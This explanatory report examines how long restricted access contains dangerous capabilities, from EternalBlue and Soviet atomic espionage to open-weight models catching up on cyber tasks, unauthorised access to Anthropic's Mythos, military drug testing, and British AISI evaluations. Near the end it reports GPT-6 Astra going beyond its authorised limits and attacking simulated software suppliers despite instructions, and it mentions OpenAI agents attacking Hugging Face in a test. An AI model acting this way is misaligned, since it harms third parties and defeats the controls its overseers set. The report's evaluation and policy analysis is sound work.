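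RUSI is more worried about the government capturing the companies. Without a common standard, each developer negotiates with Washington alone, and one that fears losing contracts or an export licence would find it hard to refuse the government's demands. A public standard would give it firmer grounds to refuse demands that go beyond the standard. This is one reason developers might prefer a regulator to the present arrangement, even though regulation would cost them money.

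A civilian department can also abuse its discretion. The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, imposed the June export controls on Anthropic. A rule requiring written reasons and a quick appeal would have let the company learn the security concern and respond to it, perhaps before it had to withdraw its models.

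## How long restricted access keeps a capability contained

When an agency, company or regulator restricts access to a dangerous capability, the capability stays contained only as long as nobody leaks it, steals it or discovers it independently. Accidents can cause harm even while the restriction holds, since an escaped pathogen can kill people even if nobody outside the laboratory learns how to make it.

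### Thefts and leaks

The NSA built EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an attacker take over a vulnerable machine across a network without a password or any action by the user. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw, which Microsoft fixed in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had been publishing NSA tools since August 2016, and it released EternalBlue on 14 April 2017.

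In May, hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. The health department later estimated that the disruption cost £92 million. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, according to the same two governments, Russian military hackers hid a more destructive program called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread around the world through company networks, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, counts both attacks among the most damaging in recent history.

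The leak was only one cause of this damage. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, but many organisations had not installed it. NotPetya also used stolen passwords, so it could spread to some machines that had the patch.

Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's tools, and they may not have been the first outsiders to have them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of some NSA tools since March 2016. The group may have recorded an NSA attack and worked out how it was done, in which case the NSA gave away part of its capability by using it.

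Spies got the design of the atomic bomb despite the Manhattan Project's tight security. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, a month before the first test. Theodore Hall, a younger physicist at Los Alamos, had separately passed on information about the same design. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, four years after the American test.

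Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Soviet physicists could design a bomb themselves, and in 1951 they tested one of their own that was better than the stolen design. They also had to find uranium and build reactors, with or without stolen drawings. So even perfect secrecy about the design would probably have delayed the Soviet bomb only into the early 1950s.

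The anthrax letters of 2001 may be a case of a trusted insider misusing a capability. Someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland for about twenty years, had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

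The evidence on the source of the spores is weaker than the FBI's conclusion suggests. Investigators matched four unusual genetic variants in the spores from the letters to a flask that Ivins looked after. But other people had access to the flask, and some of its contents had gone to other laboratories. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council agreed that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask, but concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The case against Ivins therefore depends heavily on circumstantial evidence that no court has tested, such as his late nights in the laboratory.

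### The accident at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons four years earlier. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the army did not warn local doctors. About a week after the leak, a pathologist identified anthrax when she examined one of the dead. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two pathologists hid tissue samples and notes.

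Outsiders could not confirm the cause of the outbreak until after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues then interviewed survivors and victims' families and mapped where people had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres from the plant, and farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat, said he had heard second-hand that workers removed a clogged filter and nobody replaced it.

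The Soviet government kept its secret for thirteen years, at least officially, but the secrecy did not keep the spores inside the plant, and it left doctors without information they urgently needed. Restricting a capability to a few places reduces the number of places where an accident can happen, but it can also hide poor safety from the people who live nearby.

AI developers can have accidents of this kind too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the harm spread outside the company without anyone stealing a model.

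### A secret that others discovered

In 1970 James Ellis, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that two people could communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. Until then, anyone who wanted to send coded messages had to get a key safely to the recipient, which was expensive for a government with embassies and armed forces all over the world.

Ellis had the idea but no practical method. Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, found one in 1973. The recipient picks two very large prime numbers, multiplies them and publishes the result. Anyone can use the published number to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes. A computer can multiply the primes in an instant, but would take impractically long to find them from a large enough product. In 1974 another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a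 secret key over a line that others could hear.

GCHQ classified the work and made little use of it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea and a method like Williamson's. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced a method very similar to Cocks's. There is no sign that any of them knew about the British work. GCHQ's lead lasted about six years for the idea, four for Cocks's method and two for Williamson's. The agency admitted its discovery only in 1997, when public-key cryptography was already protecting purchases on the internet.

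Better security at GCHQ could not have prevented this. Computers were getting cheaper, businesses were going to need encryption, and more people outside government were thinking about the problem. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had started working on it alone in 1974. How long such a lead lasts depends on how many capable people are looking for the same thing and whether they know it is possible. The American mathematicians did not know a solution was possible, whereas Soviet physicists knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would work, and every AI developer knew after April 2026 that a model could do what Anthropic said Mythos could do.

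Restricting access to a human enhancement drug can also fail because a chemist can analyse a sample. In the early 2000s the Californian company BALCO supplied athletes with a steroid that drug tests could not detect. In 2003 a coach sent a used syringe to the US anti-doping agency, and within months a laboratory in Los Angeles had identified the substance and developed a test for it. An army that gave its soldiers a secret stimulant would run the same risk whenever a pill went missing.

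### Secrets that lasted

All these cases are famous because the restriction failed. Any list of cases leaves out secrets that are still being kept, and historians may never learn about many others that were kept until they no longer mattered. Some secrets that appear safe may also have been stolen without their owners' knowledge. Nobody can therefore calculate from the known cases how often restriction fails or how long it usually lasts.

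Some restrictions have lasted a long time. About 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, near the end of the Second World War. Germany never learned that they were reading its Enigma messages, and the public found out only in the 1970s. But one of the staff, John Cairncross, was passing decrypted messages to the Soviet Union, a wartime ally that soon became an enemy.

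In 1974 IBM researchers designing an encryption standard found a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the standard against it and, at the NSA's request, kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, discovered it independently and published it around 1990. The head start of about sixteen years was much longer than GCHQ's, perhaps because few outsiders were studying such ciphers in the 1970s.

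Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than many people expected. Nine countries have them more than eighty years after the first test, even though the basic physics has been public for most of that time. Spies and smugglers have moved designs across borders, but a country still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the plants that make them are large, expensive and hard to hide. Restrictions on access have lasted because they apply to scarce materials as well as to information.

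AI is an intermediate case. Few organisations can train a leading model because training takes a vast amount of computing power. But someone who steals the weights doesn't need to train the model, and other developers keep finding cheaper ways to match its capabilities.

### How quickly open-weight models catch up

A restriction on an AI capability effectively ends when someone publishes an equally good open-weight model. Researchers have tried to measure how long this usually takes.

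Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared open-weight and closed models using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

This method favors open models. Epoch repeatedly recalculated the index from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model could therefore count as caught up even if it was probably still somewhat worse. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average gap rose to six months.

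Even six months may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones, and that companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

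Epoch's index covers much more than hacking, so it is a poor guide to when attackers will have a particular cyber capability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking directly in July. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model available for testing was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. AISI gave it five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, so the gap was four months.

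AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The simulation is more realistic than AISI's short tasks, because a real intruder has to connect many steps without help. But AISI has fewer simulations than short tasks and treats this result as weaker evidence. The simulated network also had no defenders.

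AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. The American testing institute CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities as level with Opus 4.6's, which makes the four-month figure more credible. Open models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

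More recent estimates of the gap are slightly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, based on an index of cyber benchmarks. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap has started to widen.

### Whether Mythos will take longer to match

These gaps are averages from the recent past, and Mythos may be an exception. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index. AISI says it cannot predict from its measurements whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI but was still far behind frontier US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

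A closed rival model caught up much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, but within weeks ordinary customers could buy a model, with safeguards, that was comparable on at least that test.

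Attackers may not need a model that matches Mythos at everything. The security company AISLE found that small open models could detect several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. But the researchers already knew where the flaws were and gave the models only the relevant pieces of code. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part is finding a flaw among millions of lines of code and then confirming that an attack on it works. A skilled team could reduce some of this difficulty by dividing a large program into small pieces and checking each one. So restricting Mythos probably delays unskilled attackers more than it delays a well-staffed intelligence service.

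### Unauthorised users of Mythos

The restriction on Mythos also failed to keep out unauthorized users. In April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed source.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group that gained unauthorized access to the restricted model worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with details of Anthropic's past practices, exposed in a data leak at another company, to guess where the model was. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple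 websites. Bloomberg's source also said the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, and there was no sign at the time that the group had got into Anthropic's own. The company does not appear to have published its findings. The reports describe people using Mythos where Anthropic had deployed it, and none suggests that anyone copied the weights, though some headlines called the incident a leak. Anthropic could therefore end the access once it knew about it.

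The incident seems to have done no damage, but it is a bad sign for controlled access. A group that wasn't a foreign intelligence service got in on the first day and was still using the model two weeks later. David Lindner, the head of security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at about 40 companies had probably been given access, and that a leak was "bound to happen". He also said, without offering evidence, that China must already have got in.

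### How many people to let in

If Lindner is right, a developer has reason to admit as few people as possible. But a developer that admits too few will leave many flaws unrepaired when the restriction ends.

Suppose that a developer has a four-month head start, meaning that defenders get a capability four months before attackers get an equivalent one. Suppose also that defenders repair flaws at a steady rate, so that the share they have fixed after *t* months is

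1 − exp(−*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the average number of months it takes to fix a flaw. If *T* is 3, defenders fix about 74% of the flaws in four months. If *T* is 12, they fix only about 28%, and attackers get the capability while most of the flaws are still open.

The result depends only on *t* divided by *T*, so halving the repair time helps as much as doubling the head start. In the slow case, either change would raise the share fixed from 28% to 49%. A developer has little control over when its rivals catch up, but it can pay for engineers to write and test repairs. Repair times in volunteer-run software are probably closer to the slow case than the fast one. By November, only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had a known patch, though some of the reports were recent.

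Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the capability in any month, independently of everyone else. If 1,000 people have access for four months, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.9999^4,000, or about 33%.

| People with access | Chance of a leak within four months | Average wait for the first leak |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 100 months |
| 1,000 | 33% | 10 months |
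| 10,000 | 98% | 1 month |

In this example, a developer gains little by limiting access to only 100 people, because rivals will probably catch up long before anyone leaks. With 10,000 people, a leak would probably erase most of the head start. The best number is somewhere in between and depends on how much each new partner would repair.

The risk depends on the number of people with access rather than the number of organisations. A partner that gives access to 20 employees would raise the four-month risk from 33.0% to about 33.5%. That increase is worth accepting if the partner maintains software that millions of people use, but not if it only wants to try the model. One company that gives access to 500 employees adds more risk than twenty companies with ten each. A developer can therefore admit more partners safely if it limits the number of accounts at each one and closes accounts that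 nobody is using for repairs.

These calculations leave out a lot. People don't all pose the same risk, and one badly protected contractor can expose everyone's access at once, as the Mythos incident suggests. Leaked weights are also much more serious than a leaked password, so a developer should let far fewer people access the weights than use the model. And the repair formula counts a flaw as fixed when the programmers finish, but users are exposed until they install the update. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each before users received the update, so the repairs themselves ended the head start for those flaws.

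A small group can also lack the right expertise. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* points out that hospitals, factories and regional banks depend on specialised software that the large vendors in Project Glasswing may not understand. An attacker who understands it could use a model like Mythos to find flaws that none of the partners looked for. The essay recommends giving access to academic researchers and specialists in fields such as medical devices.

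In the invented example, adding 200 such specialists to the original 1,000 people would raise the four-month risk of a leak from 33% to 38%, which seems worthwhile if they can protect hospitals that nobody else is checking. A developer could also run the model on the specialists' software and send them only the flaws it finds. Fewer people would have access to the model, but a list of unrepaired flaws would also help attackers, so the developer would still have to be careful about who receives it.

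## What happened when military and security agencies tested first

The US armed forces and the CIA spent decades testing drugs, chemicals and radiation on people, many of them soldiers. That history is relevant to whether security agencies should now be the first to test dangerous capabilities. Government testers have also begun to publish results on AI models, which can be compared with the earlier tests.

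A good first tester needs the competence to find out what a capability does and how it fails. It should also have nothing to gain from one answer over another. It should have a duty to warn and protect the people at risk, and to care for anyone it harms. It should keep a record that others can check, because otherwise its mistakes can go unnoticed for decades.

### The case for testing on soldiers

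Armed forces examine recruits before accepting them, keep their medical records and see them every day. If a drug causes problems after a month, a military doctor is more likely to notice than a researcher who has to track down civilian volunteers. Veterans' hospitals can follow the same people into old age.

Soldiers also face dangers that an enhancement might reduce. Lin, Mehlman and Abney argue in *Enhanced Warfighters* (2013) for counting an enhancement's net risk, which is the risk of using it minus the risk of going without it. Without a stimulant, a pilot who must fly all night will be exhausted at the controls, which can kill. Military life is risky even in peacetime. Exercise caused 139 of the 199 non-traumatic deaths among American recruits in basic training between 1977 and 2001. If a reasonably safe pill could replace some of that exercise, Lin and colleagues see little reason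 to forbid it.

Medical supervision seems to help too. One helicopter pilot recalled that amphetamines were available "like candy" in Vietnam, and pilots who took them often became nervous, lost their appetite and couldn't sleep. During the 1989 invasion of Panama, military doctors gave pilots smaller doses and supervised them much more closely, and pilots reported fewer side effects. But the fighting in Panama was much shorter, so supervision may not explain the whole difference.

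This is a good case for using soldiers as test subjects, with two reservations. Most soldiers are young, healthy men, so a drug that works well for them may not work as well for other people. Soldiers are also easy to monitor because they are under a chain of command, which makes it hard for them to refuse to take part.

### Edgewood and MKUltra

Between 1952 and 1975 the US Army tested nerve agents, antidotes, irritants and mind-altering drugs on 7,120 service members, many of them at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland. Lin and colleagues report that the service members did not give informed consent. Many of the men had volunteered, attracted by light duties and free weekends, but the Army usually didn't tell them which chemical they would get.

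The Pentagon had already prohibited this in February 1953, when the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, ordered researchers to obtain written consent and explain an experiment's purpose and hazards. He based the order on the Nuremberg Code, which American judges had written after trying Nazi doctors. But the Pentagon classified the order top secret, so some of the researchers it applied to probably never read it. In 1976 the Army's inspector general concluded that Edgewood's consent procedures had not met the Army's own rules.

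James Stanley, a sergeant, volunteered in 1958 for what he thought was a test of protective clothing. The Army secretly gave him LSD. He suffered hallucinations and memory loss, and his marriage broke down. He learned about the LSD in 1975, when the Army wrote to ask him to join a follow-up study. He sued, but in 1987 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that soldiers cannot claim damages for injuries connected with their service. He received about $400,000 in the 1990s, after Congress passed a special law for him.

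It is unclear how much lasting harm the Edgewood tests did. In the 1980s the National Academy of Sciences found no clear pattern of long-term illness among the subjects, but warned that its study could have missed one. A 1980 Army study found illnesses about as common among people who had taken LSD as in the general population. Lin and colleagues are understandably reluctant to rely on it, since the Army was investigating itself. In 2015, forty years after the programme ended, a federal appeals court held that the Army still had a duty to tell former subjects about newly discovered health risks and to provide medical care.

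Edgewood's doctors were often competent and watched their subjects closely during the experiments. Their main failure was in their duty to the subjects, whom they kept ignorant beforehand and neglected afterwards.

In 1953 the CIA began MKUltra, a programme to find drugs and techniques that could control people's behaviour, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union and China had perfected brainwashing. The agency funded research at dozens of universities, hospitals and prisons, often through organisations that hid its involvement, and gave LSD to people who did not know they were part of an experiment. In November 1953 a CIA chemist secretly gave the drug to Frank Olson, a scientist who worked on biological weapons for the Army. Nine days later Olson fell to his death from a New York hotel window.

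The CIA's inspector general objected to the secret dosing in 1963, but the public didn't learn of it until the 1970s. By then Richard Helms, the agency's director, had ordered the files destroyed. In 1977 officials found about 20,000 surviving pages, mostly financial records. Nobody can now establish how many people the CIA drugged, what happened to most of them, or whether the agency learned anything useful.

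### The radiation experiments

In 1994, President Clinton set up an inquiry into the government's radiation experiments after newspapers reported that doctors had injected patients with plutonium. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, led by the bioethicist Ruth Faden, found that the federal government had sponsored nearly 4,000 experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive material as tracers and probably harmed nobody.

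Between 1945 and 1947 doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to find out how quickly the body gets rid of it. The Manhattan Project needed this information to protect its workers. The doctors almost never told the patients what the injections contained. From 1960 to 1971 doctors at the University of Cincinnati exposed about 90 cancer patients to radiation over much or all of their bodies. The Pentagon paid for measurements on these patients because it wanted to know how soldiers would function after a nuclear attack. The doctors said they were treating the cancer, but the radiation may have hastened several deaths.

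The committee also found that between 2,000 and 3,000 service members had been research subjects at nuclear bomb tests. More than 200,000 took part in the tests, and research and training were often hard to tell apart. Some flew through radioactive clouds to collect samples, and others answered psychologists' questions about their fear of the bomb.

The committee searched the archives, got files declassified and published what it found, which the original testers would not do. Clinton apologised when it reported in October 1995. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to settle claims over twelve of the people injected, though most of the plutonium patients were dead by then.

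In *Security threats versus aggregated truths*, Tennison, Moreno and Giordano trace abuses like these to a conflict between security agencies, which rely on secrecy and feel constant urgency, and science, which relies on openness and takes time. The radiation experiments fit this explanation well, though a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept many of the Army's secrets about them.

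Openness alone would not have been enough. In the Tuskegee study, a civilian health agency left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease, and its doctors published their results in medical journals from 1936. Other doctors could read about the study, but none had a duty to stop it, and it ended only after a newspaper exposed it in 1972.

### Pills before the Gulf War

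In late 1990, American commanders feared that Iraq would use chemical and biological weapons against their troops. They wanted soldiers to take pyridostigmine bromide (PB), which can improve the chance of surviving the nerve agent soman if the victim also gets antidotes quickly. They also wanted to give some soldiers an unapproved botulism vaccine.

Doctors had prescribed pyridostigmine bromide (PB) since the 1950s for myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, often at higher doses than soldiers would take. The evidence that it helped against the nerve agent soman came from animals, because researchers could not ethically expose people to a lethal dose. Little research had covered healthy people who took PB while hot, tired and exposed to pesticides.

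The Pentagon asked the FDA to waive the normal requirement for consent. Lin and colleagues list the conditions that the FDA set:

- Troops were in combat or faced an immediate threat of it.
- Letting some of them refuse would endanger national security and other soldiers.
- Getting informed consent was not feasible.
- No other suitable protection was available.
- An ethics board had approved the request.

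A federal appeals court upheld the waiver in 1991. About 250,000 American troops took at least some PB. The former Marine Anthony Swofford later described a sergeant telling his platoon to take a pill at each of three daily formations and not to ask what it was.

Iraq did not use nerve agents against the soldiers who took pyridostigmine bromide (PB) as protection in the Gulf War. In an early survey of about 41,650 soldiers, roughly half had side effects, mostly in the gut, and about 1% sought medical help. The bigger dispute is whether PB caused Gulf War illness, a mixture of pain, fatigue and memory problems that affects at least a quarter of those who served. In 2008 a committee advising the Department of Veterans Affairs blamed PB and pesticides. National Academies committees have judged the evidence too weak to show that PB was a cause.

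Poor records are one reason for this disagreement. The military did not record how many pills each soldier took, so researchers had to ask veterans years later. Ill veterans may remember taking more pills than healthy ones do, which would make the link between the pills and illness look stronger than it is. Without these records, the military also lacked three of the marks of a good tester, because it could not learn from the results, let others check them or care properly for those affected.

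Lin and colleagues question whether giving PB was an experiment. The drug had FDA approval for another disease, and American doctors write more than a fifth of their prescriptions for unapproved uses. Commanders gave it to protect troops, not to gain knowledge. But a soldier in Swofford's platoon could not refuse the drug from a sergeant as easily as a patient can refuse a doctor's prescription. In 2003 the FDA approved PB against soman based on animal studies, which supports the original medical judgement but does not excuse the missing records.

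### The anthrax vaccine in court

In 1998 the Pentagon began vaccinating troops against anthrax, and planned to include all 2.4 million service members. It was mostly worried about spores in the air. The FDA had licensed the vaccine in 1970, mainly to protect people who handled animal hides and wool. The main human trial, among mill workers in the 1950s, had too few cases of inhaled anthrax to measure how well the vaccine prevented them.

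Hundreds of service members refused the anthrax vaccine, and the military punished or discharged many of them. Six people sued anonymously in 2003. That December, Judge Emmet Sullivan ruled that the vaccine was unapproved for inhaled anthrax, so the Pentagon needed either consent or a presidential waiver to give it. He wrote that the government could not make troops serve as "guinea pigs". Eight days later, the FDA declared the vaccine effective against anthrax regardless of how a person caught it, and Sullivan lifted the ban for most troops. In October 2004, he struck down the FDA's decision because the agency had not given the public a proper chance to comment.

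The Pentagon then made the vaccine voluntary under an emergency authorisation, and about half of those offered it declined. The FDA approved the vaccine again in 2005 after taking public comments, and the Pentagon resumed compulsory vaccination. An appeals court upheld the approval in 2009.

The vaccine was probably safe and effective enough. An Institute of Medicine committee had concluded this in 2002, relying partly on experiments in monkeys and rabbits. But many soldiers didn't believe the Pentagon, and the history of Edgewood and the Gulf War gave them reasons for doubt. Because of the lawsuit, the FDA had to hear objections from people outside the government before it decided. A more trustworthy first tester would have arranged that from the start.

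### The president's power to waive consent

US law is stricter about giving troops unapproved drugs than it was in 1991. When the Pentagon wants service members to take an unapproved drug, or an approved one for an unapproved use, it must tell them in writing that the drug or use is unapproved, why they are being given it, and what the possible side effects are. It must normally do this before the first dose, and it must record the treatment in their medical files.

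Troops can refuse experimental drugs unless the president waives the requirement for consent. Congress moved this power from the FDA to the president in 1998. The waiver must concern a particular military operation, and the president must determine in writing that asking for consent is not in the interests of national security. The Pentagon must then notify congressional committees. Under a 1999 executive order, a waiver lasts at most a year unless the president renews it. No president is publicly known to have granted one.

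Another law covers products with an emergency authorisation, which allows their use before full FDA approval. People offered these products usually have the right to refuse, but the president can remove that right for troops on the same national security grounds. President Biden did not have to do this for Covid vaccines, because the Pentagon waited until the FDA had fully approved one in August 2021 before ordering troops to get vaccinated. Some service members still objected that the doses available to them carried only the emergency authorisation.

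Formal experiments have separate rules. Researchers generally cannot use defence money to experiment on people without informed consent, with exceptions such as emergency treatment for unconscious patients. Lin and colleagues describe regulations that keep officers out of the room while researchers recruit their subordinates. The Army also requires most studies to pass two ethics reviews. But commanders choose the members of military review boards, which makes the boards less independent.

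An elected president has to sign the waiver, so voters know whom to blame if they find out about it. But the president also commands the armed forces and wants the operation to succeed, so the signature is not an independent check. An independent medical panel that published its advice after the operation would help provide one.

### Whether a soldier can freely consent

Soldiers who are allowed to refuse may still not feel free to do so. The US Navy's consent form for Dexedrine, an amphetamine, stated that taking it was voluntary and that pilots would not be punished for declining, but also that a commander might consider a pilot who declined unfit for a mission. A pilot who has trained for years to fly will probably sign to avoid being kept off a mission.

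Lin and colleagues conclude that consent cannot protect soldiers as well as it protects civilians. They propose nine requirements for a military enhancement:

1. It serves a legitimate military purpose.
2. It is necessary, meaning that no alternative offers a better balance of risks and benefits.
3. Its benefits outweigh its risks.
4. It preserves the soldier's dignity.
5. Its burdens are as small as possible, and preferably temporary.
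6. Soldiers give consent where the circumstances call for it.
7. The military is as open about it as security allows.
8. Risks and benefits are shared fairly.
9. Superiors answer for bad decisions.

Much depends on the third requirement. Suppose that 40% of soldiers on a mission would suffer a serious injury without a drug and 10% with it, but that the drug seriously harms 20%. If the harms are equally bad and fall on different people, the share of soldiers seriously harmed drops from 40% to 30%, and the drug seems worth using. If the drug actually cuts injuries only to 30%, that share rises to 50%. The decision to use the drug therefore depends on a forecast about combat, and the commander who makes the forecast may badly want the mission to go ahead.

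George and Catherine Annas, specialists in health law and ethics, argue that soldiers should take enhancements only voluntarily, on the advice of a doctor who can't be ordered to prescribe them. They also consider any use of an experimental product an experiment, whatever the commander intends. Lin and colleagues agree that intent shouldn't decide the matter, because the military could then escape the rules on research by announcing that it wanted to protect its troops. But they think the Annases overlook how much choice soldiers give up when they enlist.

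The ethicist Michael Gross argues that commanders can order troops to accept a medical risk if it is militarily necessary, no greater than the risks of battle, and shared by everyone. One soldier who refuses a vaccine may endanger the whole unit. Gross still wants consent for experiments, because they expose a few people to extra danger. Lin and colleagues reply that researchers can experiment on an entire unit, so everyone shares the risk and his reason for requiring consent no longer applies.

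Others have suggested that recruits could consent in advance by enlisting after the military has told them they might receive experimental drugs. But a general warning at 18 would then count as consent to almost anything, including drugs that nobody has invented yet. And people already serving when the policy changes would have enlisted without that warning.

Gross's argument about necessity is persuasive for a vaccine when an attack is imminent, but it gives little support to experiments. The Army ran the Edgewood tests in Maryland for more than twenty years and had plenty of time to explain them. Researchers who have time to design a study usually have time to ask people whether they want to join, and to let them leave without damaging their careers.

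The framework is also weak on enforcement. Its ninth requirement makes superiors accountable, but the court doctrine that defeated Stanley still largely prevents soldiers from suing. As a partial remedy, Lin and colleagues propose an independent group of lawyers and bioethicists with security clearances to review enhancement experiments and, where possible, the use of enhancements in the field. This would improve enforcement if the group could stop a study and publish its reasons, but without those powers commanders could ignore it.

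### What Britain's AI testers found

AISI is part of a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It cannot approve or ban the models it tests (Eastern Eye, *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*).

AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview in April gave the public independent figures on a model that few outsiders could use. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also ran it ten times on the simulated 32-step attack that it later used to measure open models. Mythos finished the attack in three of the ten runs and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

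A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Mythos also faced no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against good defences. Mythos failed a second simulation, of an industrial system.

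Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later a newer version of Mythos completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten. Luck could explain the rise from three to six on the first simulation, so the success on the industrial simulation, which no model had completed before, is more informative.

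AISI needed a harder test and spent five months building one called Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, AISI reported on 1 December that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had both solved it, the newer model in just over five hours. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A successful run typically cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

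These results are much more consistent than the ones for Mythos, but a setup error gave both models more access to the company's internal systems than AISI intended. The test therefore shows what the models can do once inside a network, but not that they could break in. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and again there were no human defenders. Even so, AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models did original security research it had not seen from earlier models.

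### A disagreement with OpenAI

AISI's most valuable finding may be that Astra sometimes does things it has been told not to do. In a simulation AISI described in September, Astra had a security task with limits on what it was allowed to attack. It went outside those limits and completed an attack on the simulated suppliers of open-source software in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra sometimes did so even after AISI rewrote the instructions to clarify the limits.

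OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had been more reassuring, describing Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised limits. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, its monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

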